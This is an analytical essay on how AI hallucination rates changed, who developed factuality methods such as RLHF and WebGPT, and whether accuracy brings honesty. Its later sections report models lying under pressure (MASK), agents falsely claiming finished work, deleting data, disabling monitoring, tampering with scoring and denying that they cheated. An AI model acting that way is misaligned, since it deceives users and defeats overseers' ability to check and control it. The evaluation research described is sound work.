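Error rates fell substantially on hard factual questions, but not on every task. The top-ranked model on AA-Omniscience got about a third of the questions wrong at first and about an eighth just over a year later, even though the question set had become harder. In early 2026, the best system with web search still failed on about 30% of the checked items in demanding professional conversations. The leading models were no better at naming real software packages than the best model of 2024, and chatbots repeated more false news claims in 2025 than a year earlier.

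These tests all use difficult or selected questions, so none of them measures how often a chatbot misleads an ordinary user. OpenAI's figures on real ChatGPT conversations come closer to that, but outsiders can't check them. The evidence therefore supports a large improvement on some tasks, but it doesn't support any one percentage for hallucination as a whole.

| Measure | Dates | Change | Comparability |
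|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience: questions the top-ranked model got wrong | November 2025 to December 2026 | About 33% to 12% | Limited; the later questions were harder |
| AA-Omniscience: lowest hallucination rate | November 2025 to December 2026 | 26–28% to 4% | Moderate; dropping easy questions affects this rate less |
| HalluHard: GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, without search or thinking | Models from 2025, results from February 2026 | 71.8% to 58.8% | Good; same questions and checker |
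| HalluHard: Claude Opus 4.5, without and with search | February 2026 | 60.0% to 30.2% | Good, but compares settings and not dates |
| Invented packages: best model | 2024 to 2026 | 3.59% to 3.63% | Moderate; same requests, but the later check removed more false alarms |
| Invented packages: open models | 2024 to 2026 | 21.7% to 4.8% | Poor; an average compared with one leading model |
| BBC and European Broadcasting Union: answers with significant problems | February to October 2025 | 51% to 45% | Poor; different questions, languages and assessors |
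| NewsGuard: false claims repeated | August 2024 to August 2025 | 18% to 35% | Moderate; similar method, different claims |
| Court decisions involving false AI-generated material | 2023 to 2025 | A handful to several hundred | Not an error rate; rises with use and detection |

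## Who contributed what, and what would have happened without them

Developers changed several things at once while error rates fell. GPT-5 had better search, longer reasoning and more training to admit failure than OpenAI's 2022 models. OpenAI's published results do not separate the effects of these changes, so nobody outside the company can divide the credit by percentage. Papers and announcements show who worked on each method first, who paid and what reasons they gave. The table uses "secret" for what companies have not disclosed.

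| Method | First developers | Who paid | Stated motive | Use in products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | OpenAI, with GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | More capable models; for some staff, better material for safety research | Certain. Secret: the size of most commercial models |
| Retrieval | Google and Facebook, with university partners (2020) | Mainly the two companies | Better answers on tasks that need many facts | Certain: Bing Chat, Perplexity, legal research tools. Secret: most designs |
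| Cited answers | OpenAI, Google and DeepMind (2021–2022) | The same companies | Answers that people can check; for Hilton, practice for aligning AGI | OpenAI named all three companies' work as motivation for ChatGPT's browser |
| Human-feedback training | OpenAI (from 2017) | OpenAI | Alignment | Certain: InstructGPT, ChatGPT. Secret: how much it reduces errors in current models |
| Factuality tests | Oxford and OpenAI (2021); US universities and Meta (2023) | Universities, public funders and companies | Preventing deception; measuring accuracy | Developers publish scores. Secret: which tests guide training |
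| Uncertainty detection | Anthropic (2022); Oxford (2023–2024) | Anthropic, for its own study | More honest models; safer use of answers nobody can check | No confirmed use. Secret: whether chatbots run such checks |
| Abstention training | DeepMind, with a threshold (2022); Meta (2024) | Mostly companies | Fewer wrong answers | Documented for Llama 3 and, for impossible tasks, GPT-5. Secret: most training recipes |
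| Reasoning | Several groups for step-by-step prompting; OpenAI for trained models (2024) | Mainly OpenAI | Better mathematics and programming | Certain. Secret: why o3 made more errors than o1 |

The word "first" is approximate here, because Nakano and colleagues trace the use of an outside store of knowledge back to systems such as IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* before large language models existed.

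Commercial and safety motives overlap even for larger models, the most commercially driven entry in the table. Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened?* that Dario Amodei justified scaling up to GPT-3 partly by arguing that it would help alignment research. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, now doubts many such justifications, including his own.

### Facebook's search system and WebGPT

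When two groups reach an idea independently, losing either group would delay the idea only briefly. In April 2021, Facebook researchers reported in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* that fetching passages from Wikipedia significantly reduced invented facts. That July, Komeili and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, replaced Wikipedia with web pages found through Bing. OpenAI's WebGPT, which also used Bing, followed five months later.

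OpenAI knew about part of this work. Nakano and colleagues don't cite the July paper, but they cite the April one to support their view that search made WebGPT hallucinate less. They also note that other researchers had already suggested using references to help people judge accuracy.

The two systems differed in design and training. In Facebook's system, one model wrote a search query, software fetched five documents, and a second model wrote the reply. The models learned from 8,614 conversations in which one of the two people could search the web. WebGPT controlled a browser, and its training also used people's preferences between answers.

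This history is the best evidence that companies would have reduced hallucination without any safety motive. Facebook wanted a chatbot that invented fewer facts, and mainstream language researchers were also studying the problem. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) devoted a section to dialogue, with examples such as a chatbot that merged Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal into "Roger Nadal". ChatGPT's customers also asked for more features, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the 2023 announcement of its browser and other add-ons, reported that users had wanted plugins since the launch.

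Hilton had answered this objection in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He accepted that researchers trying to build something useful are more likely to duplicate other people's work than researchers testing a particular safety method. But he would not have expected a version of WebGPT built purely for capability to focus "nearly as much on human feedback". Facebook's system supports his view, since it learned by imitation rather than from preferences between answers.

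DeepMind published GopherCite, which combined search, quotations and human preferences, only three months after OpenAI published WebGPT, so DeepMind must have started the work before it could read OpenAI's paper. On this evidence, search-assisted chatbots would have arrived at almost the same time without WebGPT, and models would have been trained on human preferences to give cited answers perhaps a few months later.

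### Hilton's forecast

Hilton also predicted that nobody outside the alignment community would soon focus, as he did, on negligent falsehoods, the errors that a model could have avoided. If he was right, safety-motivated researchers were doing work that the market would not have produced for some time.

He was right about the measure. TruthfulQA, FActScore, SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and OpenAI's figures for real ChatGPT conversations all count errors without separating out those where the model could have known better, so nobody can tell from them whether any assistant meets his target of 0.1% negligent falsehoods.

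The idea behind the measure spread sooner. By July 2024, Meta was training Llama 3 to refuse questions it consistently got wrong, citing research from the Technion and Google. This training targeted much the same errors as Hilton's definition and came about two and a half years after his post, so the forecast holds if "the near future" meant a year or two. The timing does not support a claim that the idea would have stayed inside the alignment community indefinitely.

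### Who else would have trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest example of safety-motivated work that shaped commercial products. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning more capable systems. OpenAI then used it to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and most of GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA came from this stage of training. According to Ngo, ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, an alignment project called Sparrow used the same method. Demis Hassabis, the company's head, had expected it to fail but later concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

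In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on RLHF, and the discussion that followed was largely about what others would have done if he had not. He was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would have used RLHF or found something equally good.

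Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, disagreed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought Schulman was a poor test because Schulman also cared about safety. Better evidence would be a team that had used the method and had no connection to Christiano's circle, but Habryka could not find one. Anthropic had used it, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Habryka wrote that no unconnected lab had used the method in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was about two and a half years, which helps his argument.

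He overlooked DeepMind, which had trained GopherCite on human preferences by March 2022. But DeepMind's programme wasn't fully independent either. Ngo recalls that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind, helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led Sparrow. The same small group of people had influenced all three companies that adopted the method.

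They also disagreed about whether a simpler method would have done as well. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo objected that OpenAI's contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and he believed the GPT-3 model had been trained by imitation. Beth Barnes, who had helped suggest WebGPT, told him that this result probably overstates the benefit of human feedback, because InstructGPT had been trained on the same contractors' judgements. Habryka pointed to the erratic behaviour of the early Bing Chat, but this is weak evidence because he relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had not used human-feedback training.

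Christiano found the argument about timing the most convincing one against his own impact. Most research meant to build on human feedback worked poorly on models of GPT-3's size and seemed to start working only later. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop the basic method and meanwhile worked on approaches that suited smaller models. That would make the contribution real but short-lived, because larger models were coming anyway.

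### From paper to product

OpenAI announced its browser on 23 March 2023, and *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps* (2023) reported the launch the same day. The announcement came 15 months after WebGPT and 12 months after GopherCite. The browser was closely connected to that research. OpenAI listed Hilton and Schulman among the contributors, along with Jacob Menick, who had been the lead author of GopherCite at DeepMind. The browser used Bing, as WebGPT had, and OpenAI expected it to be useful to customers and to help with hallucinations and "scalable alignment".

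Perplexity and Microsoft had already launched their own search products, so OpenAI was not first to market despite its head start in research. One likely reason is that WebGPT's browsing worked badly. Ngo describes it as the unreliable part of the system that ChatGPT left out.

In other cases, the delay between publication and use ranged from months to years. ChatGPT came out eight months after the InstructGPT paper. Meta applied the finding about unfamiliar facts to Llama 3 within months of the finding's publication, while OpenAI used FActScore to report GPT-5's error rates about two years after the test appeared. A short delay suggests that the developer needed the result, although it may already have been working on the same thing. A long delay gives rivals time to arrive at the idea. It can also mean that something else, such as the quality of the model, was holding the product back,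 in which case earlier research would not have helped users sooner.

Researchers who keep an idea to themselves provide a rarer kind of evidence. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus understood chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became widespread. He believes she did not publicise it widely because she feared speeding up AI. Others found it anyway. If his account is right, publicising it would have brought the technique forward by about a year. This is one anecdote about a technique that was fairly easy to discover, so it is weak evidence about harder ideas.

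### What public tests changed

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that AI companies may avoid studying or publicising findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation. The legal research vendors, for example, published no accuracy figures until university researchers had tested their tools. Without those researchers, probably no one would have published such figures, because the first vendor to do so would have drawn attention to its own errors.

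The case that academic tests were necessary is weaker for general-purpose chatbots. Companies built SimpleQA, LongFact, the FACTS tests and Vectara's summary test. Even TruthfulQA had an OpenAI co-author, and OpenAI was using it within three months of its release. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that TruthfulQA scores rise with general capability, so a developer could improve its score without working on truthfulness. Without academic tests, companies would probably still have measured factual accuracy, but outsiders would have had fewer measurements that were independent of the companies selling the models.

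It is harder to establish whether a public test changed how developers trained their models. The most suggestive evidence is that Google's models began to guess far less often after the AA-Omniscience test appeared. But Google could have made the same change for its customers or because of its own tests. OpenAI's small models also learned to abstain far more between April and August 2025, before AA-Omniscience existed.

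Public tests can also make hallucination worse. If tests influence training as much as their defenders hope, older tests that gave no credit for admitting ignorance probably encouraged some of the guessing that newer ones discourage.

### Whether the work mainly sped up AI

Some critics agree that safety-motivated researchers made a difference but think the effect was harmful. More reliable chatbots attract customers and investment, which pay for more capable systems. Hilton saw this problem in 2022. He didn't think it was a major concern, but advised particular caution about what to publish and release.

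Habryka and Christiano argued about WebGPT later that year, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Habryka described the project as reinforcement learning on the internet, which he considered close to the worst direction for AI research. The model could click on arbitrary links during training, which rewarded it for pursuing goals in an environment where its actions might have lasting effects. He did not think GPT-3 was dangerous, but he worried that WebGPT would encourage others to train stronger models the same way, and that browsing would greatly increase the money to be made from AI.

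Christiano replied that the danger comes mainly from making models smarter, and that keeping them off the web adds very little safety because a system capable of causing a catastrophe with a browser could probably cause one without it. He also thought that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat its reward, people would learn from the failure while it was still harmless. He conceded that WebGPT might have drawn more interest to the field. He could imagine that this made its publication harmful overall, but he didn't believe it did.

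Another participant pointed out that Facebook had published first, which would limit how much WebGPT could have accelerated anything. Habryka answered that Facebook's system only added search results to the conversation and didn't let the model control a browser. His distinction is fair, but it means WebGPT's distinctive contribution was browsing, which OpenAI left out of ChatGPT at launch.

After ChatGPT's success, Habryka and Christiano tried to quantify the acceleration. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he attributed at least half of its impact to human-feedback training. Christiano first called the figure unreasonable. He thought people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that it was more useful to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long. Their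 views moved closer once Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%.

In a discussion thread, Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Both guesses were rough and covered the whole product, so the part due to work on factual accuracy would be much smaller.

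Ngo argues more broadly that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic repeatedly advanced AI capabilities while telling themselves that someone else would do it anyway, when the "someone else" was often another alignment researcher. This seriously weakens any defense based on replaceability, because several people can each excuse their work by pointing to the others. He says people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power, though he doesn't claim to be confident that faster progress was bad for the world.

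Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI systems that people cannot easily check, gave the most direct reply. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment failures, so he considers it nearly inevitable that progress on alignment will also help sales. Showing that it helped sales doesn't settle whether the work was worthwhile. He asked for an equally careful account of the benefits, and Ngo answered that this would need counterfactual judgements that he didn't think anyone could make reliably.

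The criticism that safety-motivated work on factual accuracy sped up AI is in tension with the claim that companies would have reduced hallucination anyway. If companies would have done so just as quickly without that work, it can't have sped up AI much. A critic can hold both views only about different pieces of work.

### Papers and money

Strauss and colleagues counted research papers by five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and searched all 9,439 papers on generative AI for words associated with particular risks. The table uses the counts in which they split each paper among its authors' institutions. The "accuracy" row covers hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors.

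| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 46% |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 13% |

Companies wrote a larger share of the papers on accuracy than of generative AI papers as a whole, and a much smaller share of those on misinformation. One would expect this if the market rewards companies more for avoiding their own errors than for preventing deception by others. The companies' accuracy papers received 971 citations, about 40 per paper, while the universities' received 282, about 10 per paper.

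These counts miss a lot. The search looked for words such as "hallucinations" and "factual error" in titles and abstracts, so it would have missed WebGPT, whose abstract uses the phrase "factual accuracy". Oxford was not among the universities. Citations don't measure influence on products, and companies don't publish everything they learn. Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations among the subjects that both groups neglect, since papers on accuracy made up only about 1% of the total.

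Budgets are harder to compare because neither donors nor companies report what they spent on factual accuracy. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $14,459,002 in grants from the call for proposals that included truthful AI. What appears to be an earlier version of the page gave the total as $15,700,072. The money also covered research on interpretability, on measuring and forecasting risks, and on improving human feedback, so only part of it went to truthful AI. Evans wrote the truthful AI part of the call with advice from Hilton and others, and asked for definitions, tests and training methods.

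Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million, about 45 times the value of all those grants. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Anthropic's revenue is more than a thousand times Open Philanthropy's grants, though neither the revenue nor the loss measures spending on research, let alone on hallucination.

Companies had vastly more money than donors, so donors probably could not have added much by paying for more training or better search. Tests, however, are cheap enough that a small grant could fund one. TruthfulQA had three authors and 817 questions, and the Stanford study of legal tools used 202 questions. The value of such a grant would depend mostly on whether a company would have published something similar anyway.

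### A worked estimate of lead time

If companies would eventually have done the same work, its value depends on how much sooner it happened and how many people benefited in the meantime:

errors avoided = months brought forward × errors avoided per month

Suppose, purely for illustration, that chatbots give one billion factual answers a month, and a new method cuts the share with a serious error from 12% to 9%. That avoids 30 million errors a month. Suppose also that the work cost $1 million, the most Open Philanthropy offered for a single project in its call.

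| Months brought forward | Errors avoided if use stays level | Errors avoided if use doubles every six months | Cost per 1,000 errors avoided, level use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None avoided |
| 6 | 180 million | 180 million | $5.56 |
| 24 | 720 million | 2.7 billion | $1.39 |

Different methods call for different rows. Given Facebook's work, the delay for search is close to zero. For human-feedback training, Christiano's view of Schulman suggests a delay of a few months, but Habryka's longer estimate is also possible because there was no unconnected team. Without the universities, independent tests of legal software could have taken two years or more to appear, since vendors had little reason to publish their own. But these tests prevent errors only if vendors improve their products or lawyers choose better ones. The 30 million in the example would also be far too high for such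 a small market.

Long lead times have a large effect on the result even when they are unlikely. Someone who gives a 50% chance to no lead, 40% to six months and 10% to 24 months should expect 144 million fewer errors if use stays level. Half of that reduction comes from the 10% chance of a 24-month lead. Someone who moves that 10% to no lead should expect 72 million fewer errors.

Most errors also do little damage. If one in a thousand causes real harm, the six-month case works out to 180,000 harmful errors prevented, at about $5.56 each. That could still be good value, but it depends on a harm rate that nobody has measured.

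Greater reliability can also increase use. If the lower error rate led people to ask 50% more questions, serious errors would rise from 120 million a month to 135 million, even though each answer was more likely to be right. The extra correct answers might well outweigh the extra errors, but the formula counts only errors. It also leaves out any effect on the pace of AI development, which Habryka and Ngo consider far more important than the number of wrong answers.

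## Whether fewer factual errors mean more honest models

Hilton and other early advocates hoped truthful models would do more than give fewer wrong answers. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, he favoured truthfulness partly because it "relates most clearly to long-term concerns about AGI deceiving humans". He also expected truthful models to make it easier to study how well honesty generalises. If honesty generalises well, the money a company spends on reducing hallucination also buys some protection against deceptive AI.

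### Four combinations of belief and statement

A model is wrong when it believes something false, and dishonest when it states something it doesn't believe. Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the human sense, but for testing purposes, a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently to neutral questions. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, and a model that consistently gives that figure in answer to neutral questions but states a different one in another context is being dishonest.

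| What the model believes | What it states | Is the statement true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4%, to flatter the government in a press release | No | No |
| 8% | 8% | No | Yes |
| 8% | 11.4%, because a campaign group wants a higher figure | Yes | No |

A reader sees a false figure in both the second and third cases, but better training data or a web search would fix only the third, because the second model already has the right figure. The fourth model would pass any test of factuality.

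Many hallucinations fit none of these cases because the model has no settled belief. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. None was a lie in this sense, but the model presented each guess as if it knew the answer. Training it to abstain in such cases would make it wrong less often and more honest about what it knows.

### How MASK separates belief from statement

*Truthful AI* rejected honesty as a standard in 2021 because applying it would require some way of reading a machine's beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) inferred a model's beliefs from its behaviour instead. They worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers.

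Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer. The researchers give the model a human-written "pressure prompt", in which a false statement would serve some other goal, such as protecting an employer's reputation. Separately, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions to check whether the answers are consistent. If the neutral answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief about that fact.

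Another language model then works out what each reply asserts, treating vague replies as evasions. The tested model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

Some of these lies may be obedience or role-play. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and chose situations in which the output could plausibly mislead someone. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, out of role, whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases, so the model could usually recognise the falsehood. This result doesn't explain why the model stated the falsehood, which matters because a model that lies only on instruction poses a different danger from one that lies to serve its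 own goals.

### Larger models were more accurate but no more honest

Lie rates in the paper ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. No model in the main comparison stated its actual belief in more than 46% of cases. The rest were lies, evasions and cases with no clear belief.

The researchers compared these scores with the amount of computing used to train each of 27 models. Models trained with more computing tended to know more but also to lie more. The rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale from 1, when two rankings match exactly, to −1, when one reverses the other.

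The second figure may exaggerate the decline. MASK never counts a model as lying if it has no consistent belief, and smaller models answer less consistently, which improves their scores. Still, the results give no sign that knowing more facts makes a model more honest.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's 2026 project, describes seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computing power, but most of the models were about as honest as the old trend predicted, or less honest. Two were much more honest than predicted and were at or near the top for accuracy. The preview omits their names and scores, but the result suggests that a developer can make a model both accurate and honest.

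Scale's public ranking also shows large differences between developers. It uses 500 private examples, and its honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie.

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 88% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 72% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 60% |
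| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental version | 56% |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the three models with the most correct answers when AA-Omniscience launched, but an earlier version lied in 44% of these cases. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more honest. Thinking helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3-mini scored 50%, 49% and 47% at low, medium and high effort.

The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* was 96.1% in September 2025, and the top score in the October 2026 standings of Scale Labs' *MASK* was 96.3%. These scores include evasions and cases with no clear belief, which made up roughly 25–35% of responses across models. If that range applies to Claude Sonnet 4, it stated its belief in only 60–70% of cases.

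Ren and colleagues used two simple methods to make two small Llama 2 models a little more honest without giving them any new facts. Adding an instruction to be honest to the prompts raised the models' honesty scores by 12 and 9 percentage points. Adjusting their internal activity towards honesty raised the scores by 7 and 13 points.

### False reports about finished work

MASK tests what a model says in a conversation. Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or code editor, can also misreport what they did. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or made up past experiences.

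OpenAI's explanation for false reports of success resembles the one Kalai and colleagues gave for guessing. If the software or person grading a model's work can be fooled, training may reward a convincing false report as highly as real success. Training gpt-5-thinking to admit failure sharply reduced false reports in tests that resembled the training.

To see whether the improvement extended to ordinary use, OpenAI ran software over the private reasoning in a large sample of real conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final gpt-5-thinking, a fall of 56%. Between the same two models, the share of claims with a factual error fell by 65%. OpenAI had trained against both problems, so these results don't show that reducing one reduced the other.

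The exact rates are uncertain. On OpenAI's own test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, but a larger share of flags in real traffic will be false alarms if deceptive responses are rarer there. Some of the flagged behaviour was also minor, such as leaving out citations the model had been told to give.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a better test of Hilton's hope because it reports on factual errors, chat and agents for the same model. On conversations where users had flagged a mistake, GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5. OpenAI also ran a simulation, replacing the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations with one from the new model and classifying the results. The simulation predicted about 30% fewer replies that misrepresented completed work and 10% fewer that concealed uncertainty. Its typical error was a factor of 1.5, about as large as the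 larger change. Comparing two simulated models should cancel some of that error, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

But when OpenAI simulated the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a coding agent for its own staff, the model more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. These actions remained rare. In one case, the model changed a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. The script had been given the expected answer. OpenAI suspects that the model's greater persistence partly caused this behavior. Persistence makes an agent more useful when a task can be done, but it may also make the agent more likely to fake a result when the task can't be done.

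### Which agents cheat

An agent that cheats by taking a forbidden shortcut often also reports falsely, presenting the result as ordinary success. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had attempted it. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Forkast reported that METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model METR had previously tested.

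AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, in which case their denials were mistakes that a better understanding could correct.

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models on ordinary agent tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the comparison used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose.

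The table lists cheating rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and press reports alongside each developer's record on AA-Omniscience. The Claude figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Developer | Share of runs with cheating | AA-Omniscience, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | Led on neither net score nor hallucination rate |
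| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%; Claude Opus 5.5 4.1% | Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, with a hallucination rate of about 57% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4% |

OpenAI's agents cheated least, Anthropic's best model had the highest net score, and Google's models were the least likely to guess. Only Fable 5.2 has a figure in both columns, so the table isn't enough to establish how closely the two qualities are related. It does show that a developer's record on factual errors is a poor guide to how its agents behave. Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can infer little even from the developer's name.

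The ranking would also change with the kind of dishonesty tested. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* put models in charge of a subordinate AI that refused to do a task, then checked whether they lied about the result. Anthropic's models, all older than Fable 5.2, did not fabricate success, and in this they differed clearly from other developers' models. Gray Swan has also worked for OpenAI as an outside tester, a possible conflict of interest, although it keeps its test questions private and publishes a policy on independence.

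In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did so if that cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. A company that runs many agents together could therefore see far more cheating than it would expect from testing agents individually.

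### What made factual errors costly to sellers

Companies had commercial reasons to reduce factual errors because the errors were frequent, users could check them, and people blamed the product. Reuters found Bard's mistake about the telescope by looking up the facts, and people blamed Google. False reports by agents only partly share these features.

Cases of dishonesty are frequent enough to matter. OpenAI's monitor flagged about one gpt-5-thinking response in 50, and some agents on sale in late 2026 cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs. The most serious cases are much rarer, so a company could use an agent for months without seeing one, and would then have little reason to pay for protection against them.

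An agent's report of its own work is harder to check than a fact about the world. Anyone can look up when a telescope took a picture, but a manager who wants to know whether an agent ran 40 tests must read its logs or run the tests again, which is work people buy agents to avoid. Spot checks are also a poor way to tell which product is better. Suppose one agent files a false report 2% of the time and another 4%. A buyer who checks 100 reports from each should expect to find two and four false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the buyer would need to check about 1,100 reports from each.

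Users notice some misbehaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 unverified complaints about agents from public posts. Software classified 622 as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and 45 as tampering with tests. Destructive actions may be more common, but a missing file is also easier to notice than a faked test. About 79% of the complaints described negligible or minor harm.

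Customers are also less certain to blame an agent for a false report than for an obvious mistake. If an agent deletes a customer's data, the customer will blame the agent. If it falsely reports that it checked a calculation, and the product built on that calculation fails a year later, the customer may blame an engineer or a supplier. In that case the agent's seller loses nothing.

Some customers want a model to lie. Many of MASK's examples resemble a case in which a business wants its chatbot to give the public a misleading figure. The business pays for the model, and the people it deceives are not the seller's customers, so competition for such customers would favour the model that more reliably follows their instructions.

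### Whether buyers will pay for truthful reports

An optimist can reply that honesty matters more to buyers in agents than in chatbots. A company that can't trust an agent's report must repeat the work or supervise every step, which removes much of the saving. Sellers whose agents report accurately should therefore win customers, much as sellers of more accurate chatbots did.

Developers have behaved as if this were true. OpenAI presented GPT-5's more honest reports as an improvement and made reducing overreach by coding agents a major focus of research after GPT-5.6. By November, two of its newest models cheated in about 1% of Gray Swan's runs. That figure can't be compared directly with AISI's 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tasks were different, but it shows that low rates are possible in a commercial product. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents, took the first seven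 places in Gray Swan's ranking. Gray Swan intends the tracker partly to help businesses judge the risks of adopting a model, and a public ranking can save each business from running the thousand checks itself.

Developers can also change specific kinds of honesty quickly. AISI found that GPT-4o admitted to being an AI in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%. But the wording of the question affected the answers more than the choice of model did, so a buyer can't assume that a good result in one setting will hold in another.

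This evidence shows that sellers can supply more truthful agents and sometimes choose to, but not that customers pay more for them or that a seller has lost business because its agents lied. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of Gray Swan's runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and their developers released them anyway. Safety concerns could also explain some of the improvement, since the same companies employ researchers who worry about deception for non-commercial reasons.

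Buyers can reward only honesty they can observe. In OpenAI's tests with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning sometimes included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished. Software that read only the reasoning missed these cases. A customer who sees only the final answer would miss them too, unless the work visibly failed.

Even a buyer who checks the result may have no reason to complain. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent was asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The team that gave the instruction got the space it wanted, and the team using the file had not chosen the agent.
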